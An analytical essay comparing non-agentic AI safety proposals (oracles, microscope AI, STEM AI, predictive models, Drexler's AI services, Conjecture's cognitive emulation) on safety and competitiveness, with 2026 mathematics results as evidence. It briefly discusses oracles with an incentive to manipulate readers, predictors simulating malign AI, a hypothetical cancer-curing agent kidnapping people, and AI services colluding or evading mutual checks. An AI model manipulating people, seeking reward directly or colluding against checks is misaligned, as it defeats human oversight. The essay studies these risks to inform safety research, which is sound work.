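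Research on oracles also identified problems that affect other AI systems. Any system rewarded for predictions that people can read has some incentive to influence those people, and this applies to recommendation systems and to the predictive parts of agents. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* suggests that the counterfactual oracle's solution would help with incentive problems in many other contexts. Later proposals reuse the idea of a system that only predicts. They include plans to treat language models as oracles and Yoshua Bengio's plan for a predictor that can check what agents do.

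Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs are still a long way from such uses. A network that predicts the profits of imaginary companies shows that the incentives work as intended in a very simple case, but it is little evidence of what a superhuman predictor would do. Speed is also a problem. If a person has to read an oracle's warning before an agent may continue, the person again becomes the slowest part of the process, and a hurried developer will want to connect the oracle directly to the agent's controls. Nobody would then be deciding what to do with the oracle's answers, even though it would still only be answering questions.

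## Microscope AI, STEM AI and predictive models: proposals scored on competitiveness

In the 2020 overview, Hubinger made competitiveness part of a fixed test by asking the same four questions about eleven proposals. Two of the questions are about safety: whether people would like a system that really pursued the objective its developers trained it on (outer alignment), and whether training will produce a system that pursues that objective rather than another (inner alignment). The other two are about training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Hubinger answered in prose rather than with scores, and often concluded that the answer depended on something nobody yet knew.

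A proposal has to do well on both safety and competitiveness, so doing nothing fails. The overview also sets aside global coordination. It compares each proposal with what other developers could build if nobody stopped them, so a design gets no credit for being excellent under a treaty against powerful agents.

Seven of the eleven proposals use AI systems to help people train or supervise other AI systems, and aim for a system that can do most of what an unsafe one could. Microscope AI and STEM AI could do much less, because Microscope AI takes no actions and STEM AI has no information about people.

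### Microscope AI

To build a microscope AI, a developer trains a network to predict data and uses transparency tools to check that it only predicts, without searching for ways to achieve a goal. People then use the same tools to find out what the network has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Suppose a network learns to predict heart attacks from eye scans. Doctors who looked inside it might find that it relies on a pattern in the blood vessels that nobody had noticed. They could then test the finding and look for the pattern themselves, whereas an oracle's users have to trust its answers.

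The safety check may be impossible even in principle. A good model of the world should be able to predict what a skilled person will do, and to do this it may have to search for the best action, which is the kind of computation the developer wants to exclude. Even if prediction can be separated from this kind of search, the tools still have to detect the search before the network becomes able to hide it.

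Hubinger was fairly optimistic about the training competitiveness of microscope AI's predictor, because language models such as GPT-2 were already doing well, but he could not say how much effort it would take to extract the predictor's knowledge. He called performance competitiveness "perhaps the biggest question mark", since better-informed people would have to do the work that others would give to agents. Microscope AI would not help with jobs that need fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that hiring a person for each would cost too much.

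Microscope AI might be competitive enough for a few very valuable decisions. If a chief executive spends ten hours on a merger, the cost of those hours hardly matters, and better knowledge could be worth a great deal. Some customers may pay extra for a human decision-maker, who can be easier to negotiate with. People could also use what they learn from the model to build other safe systems for the remaining jobs. AI research, one of Hubinger's examples of high-level decisions, fits less well because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments.

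### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess has provided a small test of whether experts can learn from the inside of a network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman by playing against itself, searches for winning moves, so it is not the pure predictor that microscope AI requires. But the researchers used it in the same way, as a source of knowledge.

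They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, which they could compare with the network's internal activity, *z*, in any position. To find a concept, they took AlphaZero's preferred line of play and worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the *v* with the smallest total size that kept *v*·*z* at least as high at each step of the preferred line as at the matching step of the worse ones. Such a *v* represents something that the good plan increases. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

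Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then played better in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To exclude the familiar ones, they compared the network's activity in its own games with its activity in human games, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of what was left.

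Four grandmasters, who all hold or have held a world championship title, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
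| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The detour looks pointless, but the pawn move weakens the black king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later.

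The study had four players and no comparison group, so it can't show whether they learned particular concepts or just got used to strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the result a proof of concept. Their method also gives no explanation in words, so the players had to work out each idea from examples, and few fields have learners this skilled. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that even these grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another.

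The study is encouraging about whether people can learn from a superhuman network, but much less so about whether this approach is competitive. After the lessons, the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles. The puzzles were hard by design, but somebody who only wanted to win would let AlphaZero play. Learning from the network makes sense in chess because people want to play the game themselves, but few businesses have a similar reason to keep a person in charge.

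### STEM AI

The developer of a STEM AI trains it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools to check that it considers nothing else. The system might be very good at designing proteins, but it would find it much harder to trick people because it would have no detailed model of how they think. Its safety depends on lacking that model, and it may still need some of the same checks for goal-seeking as microscope AI. Even if it considers only technical problems, it could also create another system that isn't limited to them.

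Hubinger thought training competitiveness would depend on how hard science is for machine learning, compared with language or robotics. He called performance competitiveness "perhaps one of the biggest sticking points", because a system confined to science can't do most of the jobs people want AI for. Such a system would suffice if the scientific gains were large enough. Advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might cure major illnesses and be worth more than everything other kinds of AI could offer. They might also put the developer so far ahead that it could afford to spend heavily on aligning a more general system.

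Hubinger's main objection was that a STEM AI couldn't help with alignment work, which requires an understanding of people. Every other proposal on the list could at least contribute to it. A successful STEM AI might make the world more dangerous by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but not easier to align. Developers could use the system for projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain in a computer, but Hubinger was unsure whether this was possible or would help.

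### Conditioning a predictor

Three years later, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) made a more ambitious case for a system that only predicts. A language model learns to predict text that its developers have collected, mostly from the internet. The paper compares this collection process to a camera pointed at the world. The model treats a prompt as what the camera has already recorded and predicts what the camera will record next. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project, followed by the heading of a report from a year later, a good enough model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered, which gives the user the results of a year of research without the wait.

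A user of a predictive model can specify the observation to predict but not its cause. A brilliant research report might come from a person or from an AI system, and if the model is predicting a malign AI, it will write what that AI would write. This risk grows as the user asks for more impressive work. Suppose the model predicts that 1 percent of research reports come from advanced AI. If half of those reports contain a full solution to some famous problem, and only one in 10,000 human reports does, then 98 percent of the reports with a solution come from AI. If the user instead asks for something found in half of the AI reports and one in 20 human reports, the AI share falls to 9 percent.

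Much of the paper covers ways to make the model predict people instead. A user can set the scene in the past, describe a world in which nobody has built powerful AI, or ask for less. Self-fulfilling predictions are a danger here, as with oracles, and Hubinger and colleagues consider a version of Armstrong's solution, in which a random device decides whether anyone reads the output. They are mostly pessimistic about it, because other AI systems might still predict the output and act on it. They prefer to exclude powerful AI from the predicted world. But the more unlikely the scene, the more reason the model has to infer that something is odd, for example that the scene is a simulation.

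Researchers pursue predictive models despite these difficulties because predicting text is a very simple objective. Human preferences are complicated, so a system may learn to act as if it shares them before it does. A model that already understands the world needs to learn little more to aim at accurate prediction. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think predictive models pose the easiest inner alignment problem of any approach they know that might be both safe and competitive.

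### The argument that predictors can compete

Unlike microscope AI, this proposal came with an argument that it would require little extra from a developer. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the most capable models in early 2023 already seemed to be predictors. Nearly all the computation went into learning to predict, and later training, known as fine-tuning, probably directed existing abilities more than it added new ones. A developer could use the same models as everyone else and only had to choose prompts and fine-tuning more carefully. Transparency tools might require more, but any other safe use of language models would need them too.

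One objection to predictive models on performance is that agents can plan. The paper replies that people can plan too, so a model that predicts people can produce their plans. It concedes that a predictor puts effort into trivial details, such as which synonym a writer would choose, and that a model predicting a helpful human will say it is human, which is a problem for a commercial assistant. A second model could rewrite the answers to correct that claim.

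The method loses the most competitiveness at the highest levels of capability. It can safely produce only what people could produce, up to a level the paper calls "max human", which is roughly what any group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Asking for anything above that level practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI's output. The paper acknowledges that the method stops working there, and expresses the hope that the first models that transform the world will be below the limit and that developers can use them to align the models above it. Unlike Christiano, the paper does not require a method to keep working as systems become more powerful.

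### What reinforcement learning changed

The argument about cost depends on frontier models remaining predictors after fine-tuning. In 2023 the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people like. The resulting model might still be a predictor that now predicts a helpful person. But Hubinger and colleagues also described how training could take the planning machinery a model needs to predict people well and redirect it toward getting the reward directly. None of their safety methods would apply to such a model.

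Since late 2024, developers have made much heavier use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length about mathematics and programming problems with answers a computer can check, and to complete long tasks with software tools. This training rewards right answers whether or not a person would have reasoned the same way, which undermines the premise that fine-tuning mainly directs what a predictor already knows. It doesn't prove that the resulting models have goals of their own, since they still begin as predictors, and mixing more prediction into the later training may preserve some of that character. But although it was reasonable to describe a frontier model as mainly a predictor in early 2023, that description now requires evidence for each model.

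The paper had already identified where predictors would fall behind. A model that writes out its reasoning has to break a problem into parts it can solve, and the best way to do this may differ between a model and a person. The paper called this a major roadblock, because a model that predicts people will divide up the work as people do. Reinforcement learning lets a model find the division that suits it. A developer who used the 2023 method today would probably have to give up much of this training, and with it much of what makes current models good at hard problems. The method once promised almost no loss of competitiveness, but the loss is now large because the rest of the industry has moved to reinforcement learning.

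### Which models did the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics should be the best subject for a STEM AI, since its problems are clear, its answers can be checked, and it requires little understanding of people. Yet the main AI results in mathematics in 2026 came from general models. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics.

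In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then the best-known open problem about prime numbers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an "internal frontier model", developers' usual term for their most capable general systems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, of which the model had fully solved 63 percent and solved special cases of another 27 percent. They estimated the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results took a single prompt to a single AI agent. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, also a general-purpose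 language model.

Although this evidence doesn't show how well a science-only model would have done with the same budget, it weakens the condition under which Hubinger thought STEM AI might be enough. Large scientific gains are a reason to build a STEM AI only if general models can't provide them too. The developer of a general model can also spread the cost of training over customers who want legal advice or computer programs, while the developer of a STEM AI has to recover it from scientific uses alone. STEM AI could still be the better choice under an agreement that restricted general models.

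The Riemann proof is also relevant to the "max human" limit. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A thousand people could write that much in five years at 3,400 lines each a year, but mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, although Alpöge did guide the search. If models have passed the limit in mathematics, they have done so while people still lead most alignment research, so a developer would need to know where the limit lies in each field. Misjudging the limit is fairly harmless in mathematics, because Lean can check a proof whoever wrote it, but nothing comparable can check a plan for aligning the next generation of AI.

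People have learned something from these results without looking inside the models. In a companion note to the Erdős result, the mathematician Thomas Bloom asked whether it had improved the understanding of geometry and answered with "a moderated yes", OpenAI reported. Number theorists have worked through the quasi-Riemann proof and found that it combines well-known ideas in a surprising way, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Reading a proof is much easier than interpreting a network, which reduces the need for microscope AI.

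Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the full Riemann proof, by contrast, passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not why. Microscope AI would be most valuable in cases like this, provided that Claude's network contains a shorter explanation than the one Claude wrote down.

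## Comprehensive AI services: many bounded systems in place of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by the engineer Eric Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a large collection of AI systems, each with a limited job, could do everything people hope to get from one superhuman agent. Drexler called such a collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Microscope AI, STEM AI and predictive models all limit what a developer can get from safe AI, but Drexler denied that safety requires such a limit.

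### How services build other services

An AI service performs a bounded task with bounded resources. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when it returns the translated text. Acquiring money or resisting being switched off would only waste time and computing power, so a developer who optimises the system for speed and quality will tend to remove such behaviour.

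The model starts from how people made AI systems in 2019. Researchers chose a task, collected data, trained a system, tested it and released it. Each step is itself a task, and software could already do some of them, such as searching for better network designs. Drexler expected AI to take over more steps until services could develop new services on request. If a customer needed something that no existing system could do, the development services would train a new system or combine several old ones. Drexler considers this general intelligence because the collection could do any job, even though no single service could do them all.

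Automated research could also make AI improve very quickly. Progress would speed up as better training methods went into the tools that produce the next ones, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thought people could direct this research without slowing it down, because they could set its aims, judge its results and watch for problems without approving every step. Products that act in the world would need closer guidance, but he saw this as part of finding out what customers want.

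The finished products would not need to learn on their own, because a developer can collect the experience of every copy, train an improved version and test it before release. A thousand self-driving cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and the cost of training is spread across all of them, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not keep up. This is one of Drexler's better arguments because the safer arrangement is also cheaper.

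### A drug from separate services

In one paper, Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system that steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments when given the task of curing cancer. Drexler responded by applying the model to medical research. He argued that this research consists of many different tasks, and that developers would have little reason to train one system to do them all.

Suppose a company wants a drug for a liver disease. A conversational service turns the company's requirements, such as that patients can take the drug as a pill, into a specification. A design service proposes and simulates molecules, stopping when it has fifty candidates. Other services, trained to find faults, check for signs that a molecule will damage the heart. A laboratory service then tests the remaining molecules in one laboratory. If no service can predict how long a molecule stays in the blood,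 the development services train one that can.

People decide which molecules to test on patients, as the law requires. A service that predicts human disapproval can help them by flagging the parts of a plan they would probably object to. None of these systems has the goal of curing the disease, so none has a reason to kidnap anyone.

Somebody still has to plan the whole programme. In a comment on Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Wei Dai asked why a bounded planning service would not return a plan for curing cancer that causes human extinction. The bounds limit the planner's time and resources, not the effects of its plan. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who had other machines carry out the system's plans directly. Shah replied that a plan is easier to inspect and correct than an agent's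 hidden goals, but had trouble explaining why. The drug example is therefore most convincing when a person checks the plan before anyone acts on it.

### Why Drexler expected no loss

Proponents of other non-agentic designs usually admit that their designs would perform worse in some way. Drexler argued that services would lose no efficiency or generality compared with an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, by which he meant a single system that acts in the world and improves itself. Customers want results, such as a translated book or a safe drive home. If services can supply all of them, there is little reason to develop an AGI agent, which would be harder to build and more dangerous. Services would then meet Christiano's competitiveness requirement, and guidelines favouring them would not slow anyone down. Gwern, by contrast, had expected agents to prevail in the market.

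Part of Drexler's claim is true by definition. He writes that "comprehensive" in CAIS means the same as "general" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. But the definition covers only which jobs the services can do, so services that did everything at three times the agent's price would still be comprehensive but would not be competitive.

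Drexler's argument about cost relied mainly on the advantages of specialisation. Companies divide work among people with different knowledge, which lets them do things that no individual could, and an organic chemist gains little from also learning customer relations. Drexler also cited a translation system from 2017 in which small networks had come to specialise in different aspects of language during training. The example supports specialisation, but this division of work emerged in a system trained as a whole, so it gives little reason to think that the most efficient division is between services that people can name, test and replace.

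Drexler did not expect weak demand to prevent people from building AGI agents. He wrote that AGI will probably be built "unless actively prevented", because many people want to build it and good services would make that easier. He also warned that services could help criminals, and that competition could favour systems whose advice is appealing but harmful. He hoped that by the time dangerous agents arrived, people would already have superhuman services to help control them.

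### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo responded to Drexler's proposal in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with him. Ngo was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single system could do nearly everything. Ngo's main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

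Many complex tasks do not split neatly into parts. While writing the reply, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on conversations, essays and general knowledge, and it kept changing as the text developed. It is hard to see how one service could hold it while another wrote the reply. Drug development is an easier case because people have already divided it between professions, but information can still get lost between services. If a job passes through ten services and each has a 95 percent chance of passing on everything the next one needs, the chain succeeds only about 60 percent of the time.

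Ngo objected to requiring that people specify the parts of an advanced AI, or even understand them, but did not deny that it would have parts. Developers had already found that end-to-end training, in which one system learns a whole task from input to output, often worked better than designing a structure by hand. Such a system may develop internal parts, but calling them services would make the term almost meaningless, since each lobe of the human brain would then count as a service too.

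Separate services may also duplicate each other's abilities. People use most of the same mental abilities for most of their work, so it might be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about.

Ngo also expected pressure to remove people. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, or on how another system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. The separate systems might then merge into one with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

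Drexler argues that senior people will keep control of strategy, because strategic decisions are rarely urgent and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. But Gwern's point about human delay applies here too, because a board's week of deliberation would matter much more if AI systems could carry out a one-year plan in a week.

Shah predicted that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power and tend to work earlier. As computing power and data increased, integrated systems would gradually replace services, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Drexler replied by email that unified agents seem simpler only because their mechanisms are hidden inside an opaque box. His point about complexity is fair, but developers can train a mechanism without understanding it.

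Shah separated two questions that people often treat as one: whether AI systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and whether opaque systems will pursue long-term goals. Shah disagreed with Drexler on the first but perhaps not much on the second, since an opaque system could still specialise in a bounded task and have no reason to search for long-term plans.

### From a forecast to a research priority

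Ngo's last argument matters most for the history of research on non-agentic AI. Ngo argued that even if Drexler is right and the first superintelligence is a collection of services, technical researchers should still concentrate on agents with unbounded goals. Ngo's reasoning was that people will eventually be able to build such agents, which will overtake the services, and that global coordination can't be relied on to prevent this. Ngo was less confident in this argument than in the others.

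Drexler agreed that people would eventually be able to build the agents, but it is less clear that the agents would overtake the services. Ngo thought they would because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would try harder to improve themselves. The first reason repeats the dispute about efficiency, although his argument was supposed to hold even if Drexler's forecast was correct. The services would also have a head start. If they had a hundred times the agent's resources and doubled them every year, an agent that doubled its own every six months would need almost seven years to catch up, even if nobody interfered.

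Drexler wanted people to use the time before agents arrived to prepare defences with superhuman services. Dai doubted that there would be any such time, because once the services were good enough, someone could assemble an agent from them or use them to design one. Shah thought long-term planning might arrive late, since existing methods produced systems that optimise over limited periods. Dai replied that nobody knew how to build many of the necessary services either. The length of this period is therefore very uncertain, and a short one would make Ngo's case much stronger.

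Ngo dismissed coordination briefly, because it is hard and people are generally bad at it. Relying on it completely would be unwise, but so would relying on researchers to find a way to align unbounded agents, and choosing between research programmes requires some estimate of how likely each is to help. By Ngo's own account of the model, services would make it much easier to coordinate and to detect dangerous projects, if governments had the will. An alignment method also has to reach everyone who builds unbounded agents, and if it is expensive, persuading them to use it will itself require coordination.

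The argument about priorities also depends on the size of the risks. Ngo pointed out that cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth does more good than cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths. The first removes 5 percentage points and the second 4.5. These figures are only illustrative. If the risk from agents were 20 percent rather than 50, cutting it by a tenth would remove only 2 points, and work on services would be more valuable.

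The comparison also treats the two research programmes as separate, although Drexler expected safe services to help solve the problem of controlling agents. If the research that removed 4.5 points of risk from services also cut the 50 percent risk from agents by a fiftieth, or one point, it would remove 5.5 points in total, more than the research on agents would. Ngo allowed for an exception if research on services was much more tractable. There was some reason to think it was in 2019, because researchers could build and test small systems of services but could only theorise about superhuman agents.

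Ngo's argument is a good reason for some researchers to study unbounded agents, but a much weaker reason for most of them to do so, because that requires assuming that the head start will be short, that coordination will probably fail and that work on services will do little to control agents. Giving services low priority because something else may eventually outcompete them applies the competitiveness requirement to a whole field. Yet Ngo ended the reply by saying that CAIS was most valuable as a research agenda and that the safety of AI made from bounded parts deserved further study.

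### Soares's objection

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares made a similar objection in a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler, and warned that this version might misrepresent the real one. Soares expected that if developers divided AI into separate services, either the services would lack the heart of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem. Soares also thought that undivided systems would improve so fast that they would end the world before people could use divided systems to save it.

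Drexler answered that the argument does not assume the parts have limited intelligence, and that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to conspire if they had different knowledge and roles, competed to find faults in each other's proposals and kept no memory of earlier dealings. This answers the objection that the services must be weak, but it doesn't remove the danger from a single powerful service that other systems fail to check, or show which kind of system will arrive first.

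Soares is right that Drexler was avoiding the central problem rather than solving it, but engineers often avoid problems they cannot solve. The criticism is serious only if somebody else will build undivided systems anyway. The disagreement is then again about competition, and in his post Soares says who he expects to win but gives little argument for it.

### Language models and open agencies

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although he had not expected anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but one general model could now translate, summarise and write code. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that language models significantly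 weakened his claim that a unified system would be more complex. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be more valuable.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the EA Forum from the same year, explains the economics with a hypothetical example. Suppose automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. A hundred tasks then cost $100 trillion, and companies will work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The same hundred tasks then cost about $1.1 trillion, nearly all of it spent before the first task is automated. This supports Ngo's point about shared abilities, because paying for them once is much cheaper.

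The post still predicts some specialisation, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one built for a single job. A company may want a very general model to act as chief executive and a much cheaper one for translation. But most specialised models would be derived from a few general ones, and a fault in a general model could spread to all the models derived from it.

Deriving systems from the same model is a problem for Drexler's safety case, which depends on the systems checking each other. If a checker misses one fault in ten, five independent checkers will all miss the same fault once in 100,000 times. If the five are copies with the same weaknesses, they may all miss the same one fault in ten. Drexler thought developers could make copies differ through further training and different instructions. This probably helps, but it is unlikely to make the copies fully independent.

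By then Drexler had given the model a more definite form, the open agency, which works somewhat like a well-run organisation. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and further systems carry out limited parts of the chosen plan. Drexler also argued that language models could readily play all these roles, so the parts no longer had to be different kinds of system. A related design, the Open Agency Architecture, later led to state-funded research.

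An open agency is a better answer to Ngo than the report was, because general models can share background knowledge and discuss a task that is hard to divide. It is still slower than an agent that plans and acts on its own. The delay hardly matters when a city is planning a railway, but it could matter a great deal in a cyberattack.

Drexler has since kept to the same general view. The June 2025 essay "Orchestrating Intelligence", listed in Drexler's *AI Prospects*, argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler notes that people already use organisations with divided roles for large and risky projects, and proposes steering superhuman AI in the same way. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* is broadly sympathetic but lists when people might still want agents among the questions Drexler leaves underexplored. This is a large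 gap because the claim that services are as competitive as agents depends on the answer.

### The forecast against the systems of 2026

In late 2026 the most capable AI systems are general models that developers run in many copies. A team of copies may share a job, with one planning, several writing code and another reviewing it. This looks a little like both Drexler's collection of services and the unified system that Ngo and Shah expected.

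Drexler was right that many AI systems would work on separate tasks, rather than one system running everything. As he described, developers generally train a model centrally and release it as a fixed version. AI speeds up AI research mostly by helping people and other systems develop new models, so no single agent has to rewrite itself. Agents in a team often exchange messages in ordinary language, so a person can follow much of what they request from each other.

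The parts are very different from those Drexler described. His report called it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. Developers now train one model to hold conversations, write programs and do advanced mathematics. Most of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt to a single agent, so even a research problem may not need to be divided. On Shah's first question, integrated systems have prevailed, at least inside the model.

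The limits on each part have also changed. In Drexler's design, a translator would be bad at almost everything else, however much it knew, because its developers had optimised it only for translation. A copy of a general model that reviews code has the same abilities as the copy that wrote it. Only its instructions and permissions make it a reviewer, and a developer can change those in a minute. This makes the team cheap and flexible, but a reviewer with the wrong permissions could do anything the code-writing copy could.

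It is harder to say whether Drexler was wrong about demand. Companies want agents, but Drexler's report counts stable agents with bounded tasks as services. An agent that rewrites a program and then stops is therefore a service, even if it works for two days and makes thousands of decisions. The definition now covers so much that the forecast is difficult to refute. Ngo had complained that "service" was a fuzzy notion that might not make sense for much more powerful AI. Shah's second question is more useful, because researchers can test whether a model pursues aims beyond its assigned task, whether its developer calls it an agent or a service.

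Some of what present systems lack might be fairly cheap to restore. Several companies already train their own general models, so a customer can pay to have one company's model review the work of another's. This avoids training a second model just to check the first, which would nearly double the largest cost in the 2023 example. The two models will have learned from much of the same text and may share some faults, but they should be more independent than two copies of one model. Keeping people in charge of the important choices is likely to cost more because it causes delays.

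## Cognitive emulation: an agenda that accepts a large cost

Drexler expected developers to lose nothing by dividing AI into bounded parts. In February 2023 Conjecture, a London alignment start-up founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, proposed another way to build AI from limited parts, but admitted that it would be slower. The proposal, *Cognitive Emulation* (CoEm), describes systems that imitate the steps of human reasoning.

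Conjecture wanted cognitive emulation systems to have limits that a developer could predict, so that careful people could use them for other work, including research on aligning much more capable AI. It did not expect cognitive emulation systems to share human values or to be safe without supervision.

### Playing chess for human reasons

Conjecture wanted AI to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A human player might see that a knight is undefended, consider three moves and reject one of them because it exposes the king. Another player can follow this reasoning and argue with it. AlphaZero plays far better, but even grandmasters find it hard to understand why it makes its moves.

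A cognitive emulation (CoEm) copies human reasoning without copying how the brain carries it out. Some researchers have hoped to get safe AI by emulating a particular person's brain in a computer. They would trust the emulation because they trusted the copying process, even though nobody would understand how the emulation worked. Conjecture instead wanted parts that people could understand directly. A part could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it gave the same results as the corresponding step in human reasoning and did nothing in the background that people hadn't accounted for.

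Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most modern machine learning counts as Magic, and so does much of human intuition. Conjecture accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but wanted developers to keep it small and record where it was. The programming language Rust similarly prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to mark any code that bypasses this protection as "unsafe", so others know where to look.

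The design also keeps the system's abilities within a roughly human range. People were still discovering new abilities in the language model GPT-3 long after its release, so its developers can't have known everything it could do when they released it. Conjecture hoped that developers who understood every part of a system could tell in advance what the whole would be able to do. As a test, it proposed that an organisation should be able to replace any of its people with a CoEm without much change in how the organisation behaves. Predictive models have a similar limit at "max human", but a user may exceed that limit without noticing.

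The proposal calls this approach "a slower path to get to AGI", and a footnote compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which took a lot of manual work to build and was far weaker than AlphaZero, in some ways a simpler program. The comparison applies only to the labour, because Deep Blue examined millions of positions a second and did not choose its moves the way a human would either. It is still a candid comparison, since developers who wanted strong chess programs eventually abandoned Deep Blue's design.

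### Checking an invoice in five steps

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes an approach in which developers train language models for specific tasks, use them sparingly, combine them with ordinary software and keep a person involved. For example, to automate a company's checking of supplier invoices, a developer could ask a clerk how the job is done and build a system that follows the same steps.

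| Step | What carries it out | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order number and the amount | Small language model | Look at the invoice |
| Find the order | Database search | Open the order |
| Compare the two amounts | Ordinary code | Redo the subtraction |
| Decide whether "ergonomic seating" means the office chairs on the order | Small language model | Read both descriptions |
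| Pay, or ask a clerk | Written rule | Read the rule |

Only two of the five steps contain Magic, and neither can move money. If the company pays a wrong invoice, someone can find and repair the step that failed. A general model that receives the invoice and the order together might answer only "pay", and any explanation it gives may not describe how it reached that answer.

Much of the extra work is breaking each task into parts. If a company has 200 procedures like this one and an engineer needs three weeks for each, the whole job takes one person more than eleven years. A rival that spends half a day on each procedure, writing instructions for a general model, needs 100 working days.

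Each step must also be very reliable. Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, wrote that a CoEm told to do ten simple tasks in order would do them every time, because its building blocks would work with perfect accuracy. Small errors add up, as they do in a chain of Drexler's services. If the errors are independent, each of the ten blocks must be right 99.99 percent of the time to limit failures to one run in a thousand. Small blocks are easier to test to that standard than a whole task, but testing them still takes work.

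The system also does less. A general model might detect, unprompted, that three suppliers share a bank account, which could be a sign of fraud. The five-step system would detect this only if somebody added a sixth step. Leahy conceded a similar loss when he wrote that a CoEm might be a worse poet than GPT-4.

The disadvantage probably grows with the difficulty of the work. A clerk can explain how to check an invoice, but a chemist may be unable to explain why one reaction looks more promising than another. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) give the example of mathematical proof techniques, which researchers mostly pass on by word of mouth. Leahy and Alfour thought turning such intuitions into reusable software would be a major milestone. Conjecture wanted to use CoEms for alignment research, which also relies on many judgements that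 nobody has written down, so the disadvantage would be greatest in the work that mattered most to the design's proponents.

Voyager, an existing system, shows both the promise of this approach and the maintenance it needs. It uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, and later programs can use earlier ones. The network acts in the game only through these programs, which people can read. Leahy and Alfour point out that the programs from one run include sensible ones for crafting a chest or mining coal, but also one for catching exactly five fish and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. A library of ten thousand such programs would be hard to understand as a whole unless engineers kept it organized.

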